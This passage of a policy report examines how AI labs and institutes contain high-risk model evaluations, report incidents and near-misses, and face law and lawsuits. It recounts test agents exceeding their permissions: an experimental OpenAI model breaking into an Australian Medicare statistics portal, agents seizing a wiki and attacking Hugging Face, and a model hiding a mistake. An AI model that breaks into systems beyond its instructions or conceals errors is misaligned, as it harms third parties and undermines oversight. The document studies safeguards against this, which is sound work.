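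Each customer had little chance of spotting the problem alone. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of activity that looked like an attack because the test required one. But sharing a contractor sped up the repair. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and disabling the faulty evaluation protected every customer at once.

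### Guidance from institutes

The first best-practice document from the International Network (NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is sometimes very exact about measurement. For instance, testers often adjust their prompts to bring out a model's best performance. The Network suggests doing this on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the other 20–30% unseen for the final score, since tuning a prompt on the questions used for scoring would inflate the score.

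The Network briefly recommends disabling internet access "where not essential", because a model might cheat by looking up the answers. It also asks evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on and to justify the choice. But the document does not cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people, and most high-risk evaluations fall into these categories. The Network refers readers to other publications for sandbox design.

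The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* on 24 July 2026. AISI's agents took the first of their 19 unsanctioned actions the next day. Even if AISI had followed the document faithfully, all 19 could still have happened.

This emphasis on measurement is understandable, because evaluators had years of experience with misleading scores, while the first public accounts of agents attacking outsiders during tests appeared only that month. As a result, an organisation can cite many agreed best practices and still have no agreed way to keep its tests contained.

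### Agreements, contracts and standards

A bilateral agreement can settle things that general guidance leaves open, because the two parties know which model they will test and how. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that working with the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also credits the institutes with making the company's systems more secure, and says such partnerships work best when the technical teams are in close contact. Both companies mainly describe better safeguards on their models rather than safer tests.

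The review that OpenAI promised in August includes isolation, credential handling, monitoring and conditions for stopping, and is a fair outline of what these agreements should now cover. An agreement could have closed a gap in AISI's July test. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but gave no rules for using the internet.

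Contracts with outside testers can be firmer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) lists the commitments the company had asked for from every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Cyber tests should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and someone should verify the configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first decide whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Prompts should forbid the agent to use the internet. Anthropic's own prompts had only stated that the agent had no internet access.

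Nearly all of Anthropic's text is about safety, the reverse of the early documents. But its requirement that evaluators confirm a challenge is solvable also helps measurement, because failing an impossible task doesn't show what a model can do. The same check removes one cause of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic doesn't say whether the practices have become contract terms, but it resumed external cyber evaluations with them in place, so an evaluator that refused them would presumably have lost the work.

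Even a firm promise of isolation doesn't prove that a machine was isolated. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy such tests, recommends that the contractor keep a dated record of every run, including the machine's actual network access. The contractor should also have to tell a customer about a serious fault in any system used for the customer's tests, even if the fault was found during someone else's test, and the customer should be able to ask which of its past runs were affected. Without records, the contractor would have to work this out by hand, perhaps after deleting the logs.

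AI test environments have no formal standard of their own yet. The Frontier Model Forum considers existing security frameworks still relevant to the machines that agents run on. One of these is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. These frameworks mostly help an organisation protect itself, but the danger in 2026 was to third parties, from a capable agent inside the organisation. Irregular observes that the tools for protecting third parties in this situation are limited.

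OpenAI hopes its playbook will inform national and international standards. Unless someone adds the lessons of the summer, a committee that starts from the playbook and the Network's guidance will have plenty of material on reporting scores but very little on containing tests.

### One rule in seven forms

A company policy can state a rule as briefly as "no route from the test to the public internet without named approval", because staff know who is allowed to approve and can ask what counts as a route. The company can adopt the rule immediately, but it can suspend it just as quickly to meet a release date. A rival that copies the wording may let any team leader give that approval.

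An industry brief would give all Frontier Model Forum members the rule and the reasons for it. The drafters would probably soften the text so that competing companies would accept it. When the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described how its members use outside assessments, it added "where appropriate". Softened in the same way, the rule would become advice to consider limiting internet access, subject to suitable approval. It would reach more companies, but it would no longer prohibit internet access by default or require approval from a named person.

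A shared practice could be built into software that keeps the network off until someone enters an approver's name and then saves that name with the results, so nobody has to remember the rule. But the software couldn't verify that the approver had thought about the risk or had typed the name themselves. It would also control only the connections that passed through it, and the live connection in Anthropic's tests was in a contractor's environment.

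Guidance from an institute gives the rule public authority and extends it to evaluators who have no dealings with the Forum. However, the Network's wording does not name an approver, and testers decide for themselves what is essential. In July, AISI could have argued that access was essential to a realistic test. The American guidance from October, as the National Law Review summarises it, is closer to the original rule because it combines an allowlist with approval by an organisation's leaders.

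A bilateral agreement between an institute and a developer can require sign-off from both a named official at the institute and a named engineer at the developer. The institute then needs outside consent for decisions such as giving a test internet access. This makes the institute less independent, because a developer that can refuse internet access can also block a test that might make its model look dangerous, and it learns in advance what the institute plans to do.

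A contract clause would have to define "no route." Anthropic's practices permit one outside connection, to the interface through which the test reaches the model, and a literal ban on outside connections could have made the test impossible. With SC Media's additions, the contractor would also have to record the network settings of each run, so the client could later prove a breach. Breaking the rule would then have consequences, but the clause would bind only the client and the contractor, and a contractor with five clients might have to follow five versions of it.

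A formal standard would replace those five versions with one, define its terms and specify the records an auditor should see. "Named approval" would probably become authorisation by someone in a designated role. An auditor could then confirm that the right person had signed every exception, even at an organisation that approved every request. The wording might also stay fixed for years, even if new models made it inadequate much sooner.

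For now, a software default combined with a contract clause looks like the most useful arrangement. The default applies even when nobody is thinking about the rule, and the clause covers machines that the developer's software doesn't control. A standard will be easier to write once testers have tried both and learned which exceptions they need.

### A norm or a coincidence

Anthropic made an offline sandbox the default for cyber evaluations, AISI began to require a justification for open access, and Irregular announced new protocols for its test setups. All three had just had an accident involving internet access. These similar changes don't establish that they share a norm, because each organisation may simply have been reacting to its own accident.

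A safeguard is a shared practice only if several organisations accept it as the way such testing *should* be done, and similar behaviour alone doesn't establish that. Open internet access was common before July, for example, but a tester who stayed offline would not have had to explain why. The distinction matters because if each organisation is only reacting to a bad memory, each will relax its safeguards when the memory weakens or an offline test becomes inconvenient.

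The best evidence that a safeguard is a norm would come from how testers treat exceptions to it. If a laboratory connects a test to the internet and feels obliged to explain why, and other testers object when the reason is poor, they are treating isolation from the internet as a norm. Further evidence would be that organisations adopted the safeguard without having had an accident, or that those that had one kept the safeguard after losing a useful result because of it. Similar wording is weaker evidence, since two engineers facing the same fault might well write the same sentence.

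There are already some signs of a norm. Anthropic asked its outside testers to accept the same practices it says it follows, and in July it had urged other laboratories to search their own records as it had done. Irregular wants the field to discuss standards for internet access, and OpenAI promised to bring institutes, evaluators and rival laboratories together to work on shared practices. These organisations evidently expect something of one another, unlike people carrying umbrellas. But Anthropic's testers were answering an important client, and a promise to meet commits OpenAI to little. A clearer case would be a laboratory that had suffered no accident and had a good reason to open a connection, but still sought approval because other testers would expect it to.

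## Reporting incidents and near-misses

When a safeguard fails in one laboratory's test, other testers can learn from it only if somebody tells them. In 2026, the laboratory mostly decided whether to tell them. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted this to Australia's parliament in October and said they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents caused by their agents.

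### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule has to specify which events count, whom the laboratory must tell, how soon, and what protection it gets in return.

What a laboratory has to report depends on which events the reporting rule covers. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports the company's later explanation that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That would have been a good answer under a rule limited to security breaches, but not under one that covered agents exceeding their instructions.

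Those who might receive a report need different things from it. The owner of a compromised server needs technical details quickly to fix the vulnerability. Other laboratories need to know what went wrong with the test. A government needs comparable reports from many laboratories to spot patterns. The public can usually wait longer and needs less detail, but should learn enough to judge whether the laboratory tests responsibly.

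A deadline also needs a starting point, which could be the event itself, the moment somebody suspects it or the end of an investigation. A company may not report at all if it expects its report to be used against it. For ordinary cyber incidents, a US federal programme can already prevent the disclosure of information that companies volunteer to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

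### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes the tasks as research questions that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June American time (early on 19 June in Australia).

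OpenAI didn't notice the breach until it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails released to parliament. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) on 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October.

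Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for about the first eight weeks, then knew for about four weeks without telling the victim. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only those last four weeks, and detecting breaches sooner requires better monitoring. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

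Kwon said OpenAI waited four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but its notice was still inaccurate. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and Services Australia repeated this in a briefing for its minister. By 28 September, OpenAI was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A quick first notice followed by corrections would have served the agency better, because the agency could have closed the hole in August. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Kwon drawing a similar lesson, that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

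Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met these standards, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. But Australia's own delays added nine days before the news reached the prime minister's office. A presentation at NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), had warned governments not to treat a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

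The Medicare breach was clearly a control incident, since nobody had told the agent to break into anything. OpenAI's review also found activity that is harder to classify. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. In Victoria, they queried a health agency's reporting system with an exposed access key they had found, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the material should have been accessible. A rule that counted only serious harm would miss both cases. Including near-misses avoids much of the difficulty, because a laboratory can report a doubtful event without first deciding whether it was a full incident.

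### The American guidance and OpenAI's own framework

NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting in practices 8 to 10. National Law Review explains that an operator should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. The operator should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own security teams, and pass on lessons to the developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers involved.

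The operator should then meet any legal duties to report, including to CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies invite voluntary reports of both control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Another laboratory would learn very little from a list of compromised servers about, for example, a prompt that had failed to prohibit internet use. Finally, operators should share details with the public where appropriate and "as early as feasible", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. The agencies set no fixed deadline for the voluntary reports.

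NIST describes further plans in Internal Report 8621, its summary of the May workshop. MeriTalk reports that NIST will set up a community of interest where organisations can share lessons, and will examine what technical evidence and context an AI incident report should contain. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted common reporting formats and contract clauses requiring suppliers to notify customers. Common formats would also make incident counts such as AISI's and Anthropic's easier to compare. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

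OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email about Medicare. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc". It had often waited to combine several cases into one report. Now any employee can flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams to assess. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It has no fixed timetable for complex cases, which include those where it may have to notify someone outside the company.

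This makes reporting slowest for the incidents where speed matters most. The public could learn within days that a model hid a mistake in an internal test, but wait indefinitely to learn of a break-in at a government agency. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, which largely solves the problem for victims, but other laboratories may still wait a long time for an explanation.

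### What the statutes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers internal use of a model as well as public release, but its threshold is high. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of a model counts only if someone is injured or dies. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

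A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one was harmed, when the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is the closest the law comes to requiring near-miss reports. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is sensible because testers would otherwise have to report behavior they had deliberately brought out.

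New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's list of incidents but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental-rights law. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report that range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for several other kinds of harm. But the Act largely excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay isolated but reached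 a real website fits neither category well.

The table applies each rule to the Medicare breach. The dates in the last column are counted from 12 August, by which time OpenAI certainly knew about the breach.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Internal testing | Deadline | The Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near-misses | Covered | None in days | Notice to Services Australia and voluntary reports to the American agencies, with no due date |
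| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | Covered | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | Probably no fixed date; 20 or 28 August on the faster tracks |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | Covered | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Nothing due; 27 August if it had qualified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Covered | 72 hours | Not yet in force; 15 August if it had applied and the breach had qualified |
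| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Largely excluded before a model reaches the market | 2 to 15 days under the code | Probably nothing due; 17 August under the five-day limit |

The rules with legal deadlines would probably not have required a report, because the published accounts describe no injury and no attempt by the model to deceive OpenAI. The guidance that clearly covers the breach sets no deadline. Lowering the statutory thresholds would therefore do more to get cases like this reported than shortening the deadlines.

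Reports required by the statutes also go to the wrong place to alert a victim abroad. If the breach had met California's threshold, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California by 27 August, but could still have waited until September to tell Services Australia. Of the rules in the table, only the American guidance lists notifying the victim as a separate step.

Cybersecurity law often requires the victim of an incident to report it. Under CIRCIA, a 2022 American law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) notes that the rule implementing this requirement was still under White House review in November. Requiring victims to report helps only if they notice the incident. According to Information Age's *OpenAI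 grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

Australia's planned law would require developers to report incidents themselves. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that companies could face penalties for failing to notify the government "rapidly". The government has also accepted a recommendation to require reports when AI systems depart from their intended behaviour, which would probably cover a case like the Medicare breach even if it caused little harm. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report in time, but that the government hasn't said how long they will have.

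### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A report to a government doesn't automatically reach other laboratories. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share safety and security information with one another. According to the presentation at NIST's workshop, this information includes weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

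These categories mostly suit attacks on a model and misuse of its abilities. They fit the Medicare case poorly, because nobody attacked the model and the break-in was, in Kwon's words, "not super-sophisticated". A member could still choose to share such a case as an example of a worrying capability. But other testers would learn most from how OpenAI set up the task and why its monitors missed the breach, and neither is clearly on the list.

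The agreement also excludes everyone outside the Forum, including AISI, METR, the victims and Irregular, the contractor that warned OpenAI in July about the faulty test scenario. The Forum keeps members' disclosures to one another private, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how well the agreement works.

The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The workshop presentation recommends keeping information-sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that sharing doesn't accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. This is a fair concern, since a company lawyer might otherwise tell engineers to share nothing. But the separation means that several laboratories could know about a common fault while the government remains unaware of it. The presentation also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That justifies allowing incomplete first reports, though the Medicare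 case suggests that it doesn't justify waiting a month.

### Why laboratories hold back

Legal liability is the most obvious reason for a company not to report an incident. According to National Law Review, the official definition of a control incident will probably appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. A company that uses the term in a report may therefore be admitting something that a claimant would otherwise have to prove. Australia's government is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, which could increase this worry. Protection for companies that report promptly would reduce it. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, a commentary on American cyber reporting, argues that the protections for a report should still apply when one agency passes it to another, so that the government's sharing doesn't increase the company's liability.

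Laboratories also worry that reporting incidents will make them look worse than their rivals. A company that searches its records thoroughly will probably find more incidents than one that barely looks, and its reports may make it seem more dangerous. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and says it spends over $500,000 a day reviewing old records. A competitor could avoid both the expense and the embarrassment by not searching. Requiring every developer to search, and to publish how much it had searched, would make avoiding the search less attractive.

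Security is a better reason for laboratories to stay silent, but only temporarily. The Medicare portal stayed online until 15 September, so a public announcement before then could have shown other attackers where to look. The head of information security at Services Australia, the agency that was breached, also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the incident without mutual agreement. None of this justified withholding the information from the agency, because it couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about.

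### The lesson from aviation

Aviation has long dealt with the same reluctance. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

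Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and near-misses, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA, which regulates aviation, pays for the system but doesn't receive the reporters' names. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

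A similar system could address much of the laboratories' concern about liability, since others could learn from a mistake without the reporter being punished. CAISSI would be a plausible recipient because, like NASA in aviation, it has technical expertise and doesn't regulate the companies. It would be harder to persuade people, particularly foreign developers and victims, to report to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

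Other proposals would create an AI equivalent of an air-accident investigator. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* reports on a 2021 workshop about investigating cyber incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but not regulate. Such a board could explain a known disaster, but it would still need others to report near-misses.

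Anonymity is much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. An airline pilot's report can be hard to trace among those from thousands of similar flights, but only a few laboratories test frontier models. People in the field could often identify the company from a description of the test, the contractor or the model's behaviour.

NASA's system also protects the individuals who file reports, while most proposed AI reports would come from companies. An engineer who notices a near-miss may be more afraid of an employer than of a regulator. OpenAI's framework lets the engineer report it internally, but the company decides whether to tell anyone outside. A closer copy of the aviation system would let employees report directly to an outside body and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

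Pilots also usually know when they have nearly hit something, but a lab's staff may not notice an incident. OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare breach for eight weeks, so its staff couldn't have reported it during that time, even confidentially. Confidential reporting can therefore supplement monitoring and searches of old runs but not replace them.

Even in aviation, operators must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash. The comparison therefore supports letting laboratories report near-misses in confidence but requiring them to give prompt notice once an agent has reached someone else's system. Under such a rule, a laboratory that found that a test machine was connected to the internet before its agent had used the connection could report this to CAISSI in confidence, but OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia as soon as it discovered the breach.

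## What can make a practice binding

A laboratory can ignore a reporting rule, or any other shared practice, if nothing happens when it does. To be enforceable, a rule must meet three conditions, and it often meets only some of them. A law or contract must require the tester to do something definite. Some person or body must be entitled to act if the tester fails to do it. The penalty must be large enough to matter to a very rich company.

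A regulator that can impose large fines still cannot fine a company over tests on unreleased models if its statute does not cover them. AISI could write a good rule about internet access, but neither AISI nor anyone else could punish a company for breaking it.

### Promises and access agreements

The agreements that give AISI and CAISSI access to unreleased models are voluntary. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it that power. By their count, the autumn interruption in British access lasted 17 days. The British government could protest during that time, but no company had broken an obligation to it. Once a company shares a model, the agreement can set binding terms, such as confidentiality, though these mostly protect the developer.

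The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside audits, but the Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls it nonbinding. If an auditor found that a company's test machines were unsecured, the Accord would not oblige the company to secure them.

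The Accord has had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said these agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Such agreements can bind OpenAI and the evaluator to each other, but the public is not a party to them and could not insist that OpenAI renew them or act on the results.

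A public promise can also become enforceable if it misleads people. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, and the FTC has used it to police voluntary schemes. Joining Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, was voluntary, but the FTC took action against companies that falsely claimed to follow it. A laboratory that advertised its compliance with the Accord but skipped the audits could face similar action.

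Whether a company can be held to a public statement depends largely on the wording. "Our tests run in isolated environments" describes the present, so evidence can show that it is false. "We will monitor every test" is harder to challenge, because a broken promise is not a lie unless the company never meant to keep it or already knew it couldn't. Courts usually dismiss "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. Companies that take legal advice will therefore tend to publish vague statements like this one.

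Investors have a claim if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something that mattered to the investment. In 2024 an American judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue a fraud claim against SolarWinds, a software company, over a security statement on its website, but dismissed most of the rest of the case. The commission dropped the suit in 2025, so the claim never reached a verdict. A laboratory raising money from investors would have to be careful about how it describes its sandboxes.

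Legal claims that require reliance on a lab's promise are poorly suited to protecting third parties, because the people an agent harms are seldom the people who relied on the promise. Nothing on OpenAI's website led Hugging Face to leave its servers exposed, and a ChatGPT subscriber who believed the website probably lost nothing when the agents escaped. Public officials can fill this gap because they can usually sue over a misleading statement without having lost anything themselves.

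An official can also make a promise binding through a signed agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying a report by Politico, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, and it gives an official the right to act if OpenAI breaches it. But this requirement is much less specific than a rule that test machines must stay offline.

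### Whether the statutes reach a test

Parliaments have written most AI laws with products in mind. For high-risk evaluations, it matters whether a law covers a company's internal tests before release or only models already on the market.

The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

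The Act's duties are poorly suited to testing. The Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies are still using only for research or prototyping. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception to the exclusion, but this brings little testing back under the Act, which describes it as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That description doesn't fit Claude's break-in at a real company, which nobody intended.

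Once one of the most capable models is on sale, the Act requires its provider to assess and reduce "systemic" risks that may come from the model's development as well as its use. Signatories to the code of practice agree to assess these risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Signing is the easiest way to show compliance with the Act, because a provider that doesn't sign has to show it by other means.

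The Commission could therefore ask how OpenAI had tested a model that it later sold in Europe. It would have a much weaker case over the experimental model that broke into the Medicare portal, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That is plausible for models on the European market but doubtful for experimental models that a company doesn't intend to release.

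California's SB 53 has smaller penalties but applies to testing more directly. The statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that puts a containment rule in its framework is therefore legally required to follow it, even for a model it never sells. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

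Under SB 53, a company still writes the framework it has to follow. Because the law concerns only catastrophes, a framework could satisfy it without covering internet access in an ordinary cyber test. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined in December 2025 requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. SB 53 can turn this kind of commitment into a legal duty. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level, and a model can do serious damage to someone's server without reaching it.

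New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that works in both states, the main effect would be that a second state could sue it.

Two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern those who check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill as introduced set rules for how laboratories should contain a test. But a certifying body could make containment a condition of certification, which would give developers that wanted the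 legal defence a good reason to comply.

The federal FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would cover both the development and deployment of the most advanced models. Developers' duties would depend on their size and include risk-management frameworks and independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the audits.

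The bill covers development, so it could apply to internal tests if Congress keeps that language. But its standard is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, so it has the same difficulty as SB 53 with smaller incidents. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, explains that the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Testers would need that change because a gap such as an open network connection can exist long before there is an emergency.

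The sponsors want uniform national standards to replace the patchwork of state measures, which includes Illinois' SB 315. If Congress overrode the state laws, SB 53's duty to follow a published framework might disappear. The value of replacing state duties with federal ones would depend on how strong the federal duties were.

All these measures mainly target developers or their auditors. Yet AISI and Irregular, which are neither, were responsible for test environments from which agents reached strangers in 2026. A frontier-AI statute applies to such organisations only indirectly, when a developer passes its duties on by contract.

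### The California suit and the FTC investigation

Older laws against misleading or endangering the public apply to companies whether or not they have released a product. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing under two of these laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

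The state bases its unfair-competition claim partly on OpenAI's alleged assurances to the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment. The same law covers business practices that are unlawful for other reasons, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also relies on the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems.

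A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing does this because any computer connected to the internet could be the next target, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. This is the more ambitious claim because it doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so it could in principle apply to a laboratory that had made no promises.

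The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK notes that the figure is the company's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. We can't compare the figure with AISI's 19 actions or Anthropic's seven affected runs without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control.

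OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other laboratories' agents broke into systems too, so this is a reasonable complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests. OpenAI also denies obstructing the investigation and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. The state says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

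A suit over testing is unusual. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT, a product that people in Florida use (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In the California case, the models were experimental and most of the known victims were not customers. If California wins, laboratories will no longer be able to assume that consumer law applies only after release.

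The size of the penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on reviewing old records. But a court could also count misleading statements as violations. In a case about surgical mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on false advertising, because the courts counted hundreds of thousands of violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

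A court order could matter more than any money OpenAI has to pay. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards. He also expects that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow notes that this may not happen if the parties settle before trial.

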